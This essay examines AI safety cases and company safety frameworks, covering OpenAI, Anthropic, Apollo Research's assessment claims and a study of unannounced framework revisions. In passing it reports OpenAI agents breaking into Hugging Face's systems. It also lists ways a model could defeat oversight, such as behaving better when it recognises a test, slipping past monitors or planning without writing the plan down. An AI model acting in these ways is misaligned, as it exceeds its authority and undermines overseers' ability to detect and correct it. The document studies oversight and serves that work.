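*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do it. In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and their collaborators published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skill to help with serious cyberattacks. A developer using the template identifies ways the model could cause harm, chooses tasks the model would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm, and shows that it fails them.

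A safety case that relies on a model lacking a dangerous ability no longer holds once the model gains that ability. So in 2025 the institute's researchers helped sketch one case for a model that might be trying to cause harm but whose developer can stop it, and another for a model trained through debates between AI systems. Both were worked outlines, not approvals of real products.

Developers had meanwhile promised something similar in their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, committed to writing an "affirmative case" for sufficiently capable models that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing unintended goals and explain how the company had reduced these risks to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), which quotes this commitment, also lists the bodies that would review such matters, all of which belong to the companies: Anthropic's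 board and trust, Google DeepMind's internal councils and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic also published a report in 2025 on the safeguards around one of its models.

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

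The guidelines cover how to train a model to behave, how to contain it and how to monitor it. For example, a developer would store records of the model's actions where nobody can edit them, and an alert would automatically pause a training run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

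Two of the procedures relate directly to the Nimrod's failings. Staff record dissents and imagine in advance how the run could go wrong, so people who doubt the conclusion can put their doubts in the document. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must then approve the run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes. He thinks the list is good, but that following all of it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

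OpenAI had called safety cases an aspiration seven weeks before 18 November. By that date, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that its requirements slowed the release of models. Either its practice advanced quickly or it now applies the term to something less demanding. If this account is accurate, a formal argument has begun to affect decisions, which the Nimrod document never did. But OpenAI groups safety cases with other new requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay they caused.

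### A case that outsiders can test

Two days before that statement, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which show how an AI safety case is structured. The right-hand column gives a possible defeater for each claim.

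| Claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The graders gave high marks to some runs that had cheated unnoticed |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model recognises tests and behaves better in them |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | The monitors overlooked an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

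The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model made five attempts and each had a 60 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of all five going undetected would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, so a clean record would be good evidence against such attempts. If each attempt had only a 10 per cent chance of detection, all five would go undetected 59 per cent of the time. A clean record would then be weak evidence, much like the argument that an aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years.

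Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Another assessor, Transluce, will receive safety-case documentation, and it and OpenAI intend a later phase that would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That information would be especially useful, because even an excellent safety case may accompany a decision that managers had already made. Mowshowitz objects that the four projects are short, that assessors get far less access than an employee has, and that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If the assessors read the material, they will still be closer to the work than QinetiQ's advisers were.

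### Would a company stop if it could not make the case?

A high-assurance safety case would have to show that a very capable AI is extremely unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Sceptics doubt that companies will produce one in the next few years, for technical and commercial reasons.

To keep total risk below 0.25 per cent, a developer would first have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, which could take years of expensive work. It would also have to rule out that the model was behaving well to gain an opportunity later. If favourable tests brought the probability of this down to 3 per cent, the developer would still need safeguards that cut the remaining risk twelvefold. The methods for doing this are new, and a team in a hurry may not be able to show that the methods' assumptions hold.

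A company that failed might then have to pause for years while rivals continued. Its managers may think a pause would ruin the company. They may also believe, perhaps sincerely, that the world is safer with their company at the frontier than with a more reckless one in its place. On this view, a safety case is likely to stop a company only when the delay is short, and researchers would be wasting effort on tests that could support a launch but would not prevent one if they went badly.

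One reply is that a company can use a weaker target, such as keeping the risk below 5 per cent. That case would be easier to make, and writing it might help engineers find a neglected weakness, as writing a pollution plan can help a manager find a leaking valve. But if the company will proceed whatever the answer, the document analyses the risk without affecting whether the company takes it. Another reply is that AI systems will speed up safety research, which may help if developers can trust those systems.

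OpenAI's recent conduct counts somewhat against the sceptics, since the company paused training and held back a model in 2026 when it could have continued. But these were delays of days or weeks, or the loss of one release, so they don't test the prediction about a pause of several years. The commercial part of the argument is also weaker if every developer faces the same requirement. Offshore operators could not gain an advantage by skipping the safety case, because no British platform could run without one.

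### Who decides what is safe enough?

Even a sound safety case needs a defined limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West use an example from engineering, where safety integrity levels set how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. Level 2 allows a failure rate between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and level 3 between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. An AI monitor that missed 1 dangerous action in 500, or 0.2 per cent, would meet level 2 but not level 3 on the same evidence.

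Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators should set such limits, while engineers measure whether a system meets them. They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They complain that AI companies set the limit and judge the result themselves. They criticise Google DeepMind for proposing to derive a robustness target from a safety case, because they think the target should come first. They also object to claims that rely on undefined and unquantified terms, such as the claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

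A company that chooses the limit after seeing its test results can classify almost any system as acceptably safe. This resembles text adjustment, in that the author makes the description true by moving the standard. It can happen without dishonesty, because managers who have spent a year on a model may sincerely find reasons why 0.2 per cent is good enough.

The title of Khlaaf and Myers West's paper refers to a larger self-fulfilling prophecy. Americans who fear losing an AI race to China may lower safety standards to adopt AI faster, and then depend on insecure systems that China can exploit. Their fear would then help to make the United States weaker against China. Khlaaf and Myers West present this as a danger, and several of the steps might not happen. For example, the armed forces might not rely on systems that perform badly.

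In April 2025 they said the concern about models acting on their own was speculative, but the attack on Hugging Face has since provided a concrete example. Their demand for numbers is also harder to meet for AI than for a shutdown valve, which engineers can test thousands of times under nearly identical conditions. Neither weakness in their case gives a developer a better claim to set the limit alone.

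OpenAI has since proposed that several developers share a set of limits, and that each developer show its safeguards are adequate before exceeding one. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not decided where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to exceed it.

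## Accounts from inside AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the safety framework it had first adopted in 2023. Anthropic (2026) assessed how the old framework had worked, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a longer personal assessment the same day. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea of such frameworks in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full time in January 2025. He could therefore describe firsthand what staff did because of the policy.

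Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic left the fourth level and above largely undefined. The company had committed to pause if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. It hoped that the policy would make its staff finish safeguards in time and lead rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when models crossed the thresholds, companies and governments would agree about the danger, and that governments would then help with the safeguards no company could manage alone.

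### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. Since October 2024, its policy had required it to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so uncertainty was a reason to apply the safeguards.

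The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that scan each request and response to block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They were meant to resist universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks and let vetted customers apply for exemptions. It limited how fast data could leave its systems to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

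Anthropic developed the classifiers after it had written the policy, so the policy did not codify an existing practice. The company had also decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them, partly to gain practice. A cautious company might have done the same without a written threshold, so selection remains a possible explanation.

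Anthropic also left an older promise unmet at the same launch. In 2023 it said it would define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, but its policy of 14 May 2025 did not publicly define the fourth level, as *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which is a case of text adjustment whatever its merits.

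### Defences that needed many departments

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not be as resistant to jailbreaks as they are now, for the uses its classifiers target, without something very much like the policy. Anthropic makes the same claim more briefly. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them, but much of the policy's effect came later, when the company had to deploy them.

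Staff had to keep the classifiers cheap and fast, build them into the systems that serve customers, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, rule on exemptions, and make sure that other companies selling access to the models ran the same safeguards. The people involved had different managers and other priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with many of the departments and could point to a goal that the company had published.

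A small change in each department's conduct can produce a large change in the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the defence needs all six of these jobs and that each department, left alone, would do its job properly 80 per cent of the time. All six would then succeed only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If a published goal raised each department's rate to 95 per cent, all six would succeed about 74 per cent of the time.

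If Karnofsky is right, this is a self-fulfilling effect, because the policy described a company that resists persistent attempts to misuse its models for weapons, and people at the company made that description more accurate. The narrowness of the defences fits his account, since a company that was simply cautious might have spread its effort over more kinds of misuse. But such a company might also have started with biological weapons, which are among the worst things a model could help with. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

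Karnofsky describes a second such effect, which came from having to write things down. In May 2025, Anthropic produced a report on its safeguards to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the third level. Karnofsky worked on the report and says that collecting the information in one place showed the company its weakest points. Later, when staff considered granting an exemption or changing how a classifier worked, people often objected that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The report did not prevent staff from loosening a safeguard, but they had to be willing to defend doing so. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, nobody seems to have expected readers to ask for such explanations.

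### Security work and its cost

The policy also led to a company-wide effort on security, which Karnofsky judges more mixed. He thinks the increased effort was good, but he is less sure about the focus on model weights, for which he accepts some responsibility, and the work on limiting outgoing data. Both may have drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect the company against a wide range of attacks.

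Staff disagreed about what the third level required. Some thought it meant stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met this less demanding requirement even without the limits on outgoing data. A self-fulfilling effect depends on how staff interpret the standard, and here the two groups had different ideas of what the company was supposed to become.

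Whether the security effort defeated itself depends on which assets the neglected basics would have protected. If a thief could reach the model weights through an ordinary weakness, the policy may have left the weights less secure than a more balanced effort would have. If the basics mattered mainly for other assets, such as customer data, Anthropic came closer to the security its policy described but may still have become less secure overall. Karnofsky presents the underinvestment as a worry and offers no measurements that would settle the question.

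### Thresholds that were too expensive to cross

Karnofsky's clearest example of a policy working against itself concerns the higher levels of Anthropic's policy. Most readers took these to mean that the company would have to protect its most capable models from theft by governments. Its leaders thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's business so tightly that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the strongest grade of security against states is "currently not possible".

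Karnofsky says the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could either try long-shot projects or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. If the company had found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause alone, a great sacrifice that he thought would do little good for anyone. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

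That pressure could do most harm when the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

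Evaluators might be able to place a model only somewhere between 40 and 60 on a scale where the threshold is 50, so that either verdict is defensible. If crossing the threshold means running a classifier that adds moderately to computing costs, they can easily err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did in May 2025. If it means stopping work for two years, they will be tempted to place the model at 49 on the same evidence. Under a framework, a company is supposed to measure first and then accept the consequences, but severe consequences can make the measurement less honest. This would be a self-defeating effect if it changed a verdict. Karnofsky reports the pressure but denies that it has done so, so there is a motive for the effect but no known instance of it.

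The new policy removes much of the motive by dropping the automatic pause. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger and its reasons for going ahead. Staff can be more candid in these reports because an alarming conclusion does not automatically trigger a pause. But Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a company that deployed a model in breach of a pause commitment would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They expect much less reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and justifies deployment anyway.

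### Targets that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that a public target changes a company most when it is ambitious but achievable, and that it should also be "robustly beneficial", meaning that it will still look worth the effort when circumstances change. Resistance to jailbreaks was hard but turned out to be possible. Some people read the security standard as achievable but not very ambitious, while others read it as ambitious but impossible. The higher levels were out of reach, so they produced anxiety rather than work. These targets had been derived from what would make the risk low, without considering what a company could do.

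Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. The company will report whether it meets each goal, and promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. When choosing the goals, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it could be done.

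His rule is plausible, but he drew it from three cases whose outcomes he already knew. Nobody could be sure in 2023 that strong defences against jailbreaks were achievable, so a company that insisted on achievable targets might have left them out. Goals that every team accepts in advance may also be close to what the teams would have done anyway, in which case the company will meet them and the roadmap will have changed little.

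Whether a target is achievable also depends on what the company is willing to give up. Protection against governments was unachievable assuming Anthropic would keep developing models at roughly its current speed. Anyone who finds a long pause acceptable will not agree that the old targets were badly chosen. Karnofsky accepts that the new approach cannot guarantee low risk. He wants the largest reduction in risk for a given amount of commercial sacrifice, because he expects staff to follow the wording but not the purpose of demands they find unreasonable, and eventually to turn against the whole policy.

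### Who relied on the promise to pause?

The largest change in the new version is that Anthropic no longer implies it will stop on its own if it cannot keep risk acceptably low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The company's stated reason is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

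Critics say that people relied on Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects some of the evidence. In 2023, when someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied sharply that it did, and quoted the text: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit serving AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Other critics say people chose jobs because of the promise. If so, Anthropic gained staff and goodwill from a commitment it later withdrew.

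According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in something like an extreme emergency, while the second version allowed it to lower safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to act. Mowshowitz considers the new position a large step beyond this, because Anthropic is now prepared to reach a dangerous threshold first.

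Karnofsky accepts that the policy gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But he says that the company had always reserved the right to revise it, that METR's original proposal included a similar exception, and that he had never counted on companies pausing voluntarily. He expected the policy to change fundamentally because it was a new kind of policy. He says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of those promises. Hubinger says he meant that the lines were clear, not that they would never move.

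Much of this reply does not answer Habryka's complaint. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but thinks the company should still be held accountable for having made the promise. Outsiders learn little from a company's right to revise its policy if employees insist in conversation that the company is bound by it. However, a dozen private conversations do not establish what most employees believed, and Habryka was already arguing with Anthropic about another supposed promise, that it would not advance AI capabilities.

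The dispute matters because a commitment can change conduct through people's belief in it. Staff who think their company may have to stop training will work harder on the safeguard that would let it continue. Karnofsky doubts that this threat did much. In his experience, most of the policy's force came from everyone knowing that leaders had publicly backed a goal, so missing it would bring embarrassment and poor performance reviews. The roadmap keeps this pressure to meet public goals without the threat of having to stop training, and he calls it an open question whether it will be as powerful. The question can't be settled from the ASL-3 work, because staff were under both pressures at the time.

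Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. On that view, the new policy matches the company better because Anthropic revised the text rather than its behaviour. They fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

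### If everyone believes that nobody will pause

Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. Such a premise might help make itself true, because each company has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. Mowshowitz warns that treating cooperation as impossible will weaken other companies' willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

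Whether the belief changes what the companies do depends on what they want. The table gives invented values for a company with one rival, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| It continues and the rival pauses | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It pauses and the rival continues | 1 | 1 | 1 |

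Frank and colleagues had their students play the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting corresponds to continuing here. In the assurance game, the company wants to pause if the rival will too. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. Two such companies will both pause if each expects the other to, and both continue if neither expects the other to pause, so pessimism is self-fulfilling in this game.

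Karnofsky rejects the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a pause, so his argument is strongest if these companies would refuse even a joint pause, like the determined racer in the last column. The belief that such a rival will continue is correct, and a more hopeful announcement from Anthropic would not change its mind. Karnofsky declines to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check his claim about them.

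In the policy itself, Anthropic gives a somewhat different reason for the change, a "collective action problem", which suggests that the companies would all be better off under a shared restraint. Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. The difference affects the remedy, because companies with a collective action problem might welcome an agreement, while a company determined to race would have to be forced to accept restraint.

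An appendix to the policy leaves some room for cooperation. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their overall reduction of risk and delay its own models until it can. "Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will also delay such a model for as long as it has a clear lead. These are roughly the promises that a company in an assurance game would make. But Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have. If every company waits for strong evidence about the others, all may continue even though all would have preferred to stop.

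The belief could also come true through politics. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused now to raise the alarm would look deluded, because it could not prove that the danger was high, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He adds that a company in the lead can most credibly propose that everybody stop. Critics answer that companies partly shape public opinion, and that legislators who hear a safety-minded developer call a lone pause pointless may conclude that any pause would be pointless. Karnofsky agrees that the public cannot leave the matter to companies, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

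None of this shows that the premise has changed anyone's decision. OpenAI paused alone in 2026, but only briefly. The case for a self-fulfilling effect would be stronger if a rival that had been willing to pause said it no longer was because of Anthropic's change.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Karnofsky promoted the idea behind the first policy and led the writing of the third version, so he is judging his own work in both cases. He reports successes that justify keeping such a policy and failures that justify the revision he had wanted since February 2025. One critic pointed out that he also stands to gain from Anthropic's growth, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The company's own assessment does not independently confirm his, because it comes from the leadership he advises.

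Some of what he says is awkward for him, which makes it more credible. He doubts whether the jailbreak work was the best use of researchers' time, takes some blame for the focus on model weights, and admits that the new roadmap may prove weaker than the old commitments. He also describes particular tasks and recurring conversations, which colleagues could contradict. Mowshowitz harshly criticizes the broken promise but accepts that Anthropic developed modestly stronger safeguards. He adds that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

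The claim that these safeguards would not otherwise exist is much harder to support, because nobody observed Anthropic in 2025 without the policy. Karnofsky arrived after it was in force, so he could not compare the company before and after adoption from his own experience. Many Anthropic employees worried about biological weapons, and they might have used another argument to get the classifiers into the product. He could answer that employees with good arguments often fail to coordinate six departments. He is well placed to know what reasons people gave for their actions, and "the policy requires it" may have settled arguments. It may also have been a convenient justification for what leaders had already decided to do.

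It is also unclear how far his account applies to other developers. OpenAI has said that its new processes slow releases, but in much less detail. Anthropic claims some credit for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its own, and says that some companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, but a company can copy a safeguard without working as Anthropic does. Karnofsky thinks that such policies depend on some employees taking them seriously, and that a company that made a commitment only to look good will probably ignore it until it becomes a burden and then abandon it.

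### Fourteen legal requirements at a small company

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies how developers at an AI start-up responded to the European Union's AI Act. The company makes software for training and guiding industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related jobs. Its products do not fall into the Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to prepare. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, so he had access that outsiders rarely get.

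He drew 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025 eight employees, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes discussing them with him and an outside facilitator. Working in three groups, they noted what the company already did and suggested ways to meet each requirement. Together they then charted the suggestions by impact and effort. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for the next eight weeks.

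The developers were keen on requirements that helped them or their users. The Act requires systems to log their activity automatically, and the developers already wanted logs to trace faults that customers reported, so they installed one tool for both purposes. Other rules described what the company was already doing, so it only had to document its practice. For example, it had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI, and a check found that the product's existing labels and messages did so.

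The team rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high in effort and low in impact. They called the benefits of documentation beyond compliance "negligible", and saw formal risk management as something for auditors, since the team already looked for risks while testing and reviewing code. Because the company used other developers' models and did not train its own, the team could not tell what the data governance rule required of it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think developers are likely to comply superficially with requirements that seem to serve only outside verification.

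Two participants wrote afterwards that they had begun to see regulation as a possible way to improve the product. But seven of the eight still agreed that regulation competed with product quality for time. The colleague responsible for compliance ran the study, which may have made their answers more positive. A start-up preparing early for rules that barely apply to it also has little in common with a company deciding whether to release a model worth billions.

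The low rating for documentation is still a problem for safety frameworks, because outside inspectors depend on the records these developers valued least. Anthropic's safeguards report was also written partly for outsiders, but by Karnofsky's account it affected later decisions because staff knew they would have to explain any change to its readers. The start-up's developers were not writing for readers like that. If an auditor had come back with questions every few months, they might have come to care about the documents, or they might only have learned to write documents that satisfy auditors.

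## How framework texts changed and became law

Outsiders need a framework's earlier versions and a reliable account of what changed to detect text adjustment, in which a company rewrites its framework to fit its conduct. Zhu found in *Silent Revision* (2026) that companies leave much of what they change out of their own accounts.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu then took twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version. Matching each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one, and adding those that appeared only in the newer text, produced 710 entries.

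Here, a commitment is any statement that ties a company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Present-tense descriptions such as OpenAI's "We do not deploy" count as the strongest kind. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result.

Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if the reader would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the subject but not what happened to it, and silent if the account omits the subject. For example, Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog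 mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which is a partial announcement because the reader can't tell whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

The study reports two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its revisions, which leaves eight pairs from the other six developers. They contain 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and passed over 118. The strict rate is therefore 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent.

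| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
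| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |

These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments and announces only one of the changes, the other two count as unannounced. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

Longer accounts were hardly more complete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but fully announced 28 of its 86 material changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most complete kind of account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full. The redline marked all five material changes, while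 the accompanying summaries fully announced three.

### Weakened, strengthened and new commitments

When companies changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Across all twelve pairs, 306 existing commitments changed, and 230 of these (75 per cent) were weakened, removed or moved to another document. Meta, for instance, replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high-risk threshold, and announced this in its changelog.

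The 75 per cent figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. However, a new commitment can be trivial, and a third of the 173 come from Meta's 2026 revision. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, but excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75 per cent only to 70 per cent. Companies therefore loosened existing commitments much more often than they tightened them, but the frameworks as a whole may not have become weaker.

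Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, they failed to announce 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. The unannounced share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs, though some pairs contain only a few strengthenings, and OpenAI's contains two. By the lenient measure, the shares are nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies thus mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less clear about the direction of the change.

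Zhu thinks this pattern fits something close to symbolic adoption, but does not claim anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added.

### How far to trust the coding

A language model from Anthropic's Claude family helped to code the 710 entries, and the later checks also relied on Claude models. Zhu was the only person who coded the texts, and also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes with an account, so Claude helped to code its own developer's text. Every entry includes the original passages, so others can check the coding.

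Coders agreed more closely on whether a commitment had materially changed than on whether the company had announced the change. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models reached 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on whether it was announced, below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions. They mostly disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

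Disputes of this kind had already led Zhu to re-examine 249 entries, which lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, and the finding that companies announce weakenings less often still held. These two results are therefore more dependable than the lenient rate. No one has done a similar study of other regulated documents, so nobody knows whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

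### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, it covered a model that "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, where the threshold covers only a model that "has been used" to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates".

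Zhu points out that the new text omits the number. Under the old text, a reader could tell that AI progress at 1.9 times its 2020–2024 pace was close to the threshold. The new text doesn't specify how much acceleration counts, or which years to use in measuring the normal pace. The removal of "can" may matter even more. The old threshold could apply to a model before anyone had used it for research, but the new one applies only after the model has accelerated progress, which is late for a precaution.

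xAI removed a number too. Its limit on how often a deployed model may lie on an honesty test was still in the framework in December 2025. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement about whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, and gave no explanation. A future model that lied as often as xAI's 2025 coding model would break no numerical rule. This looks like text adjustment, but "systemic risk" is the term used in European law, so xAI may have been fitting its framework to the regulator's vocabulary.

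### Why a changed promise is not changed conduct

Zhu left out the reports that companies publish about individual models, so the study covers what companies promised, not what they did. Changes in the two may not match, since a company can weaken a promise it never kept or continue a practice after dropping the promise. OpenAI's text and conduct on outside testing moved in opposite directions. In April 2025 it dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, kept outside testing only as an option, and did not mention the change in its changelog. In September 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors.

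A company that loosens a commitment may be changing its text to match what its staff already do. It may also have learned that a test was useless, or it may be relaxing its text and its conduct together. To show that a company changed its text to match existing conduct, one needs evidence of what staff were doing under the old version.

OpenAI's original framework sorted risks into low, medium, high and critical. In the same revision, the company removed the lower two levels because "those levels were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". The change brought the text closer to what staff were already doing, and there is no sign that the work itself changed.

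### What the frameworks required in the first place

A vague framework needs little revision to match a company's conduct, because almost any conduct is consistent with it. The twelve frameworks scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are partly due to companies not adopting practices that others already use. Each score applies to one version of a framework and may not hold after a revision.

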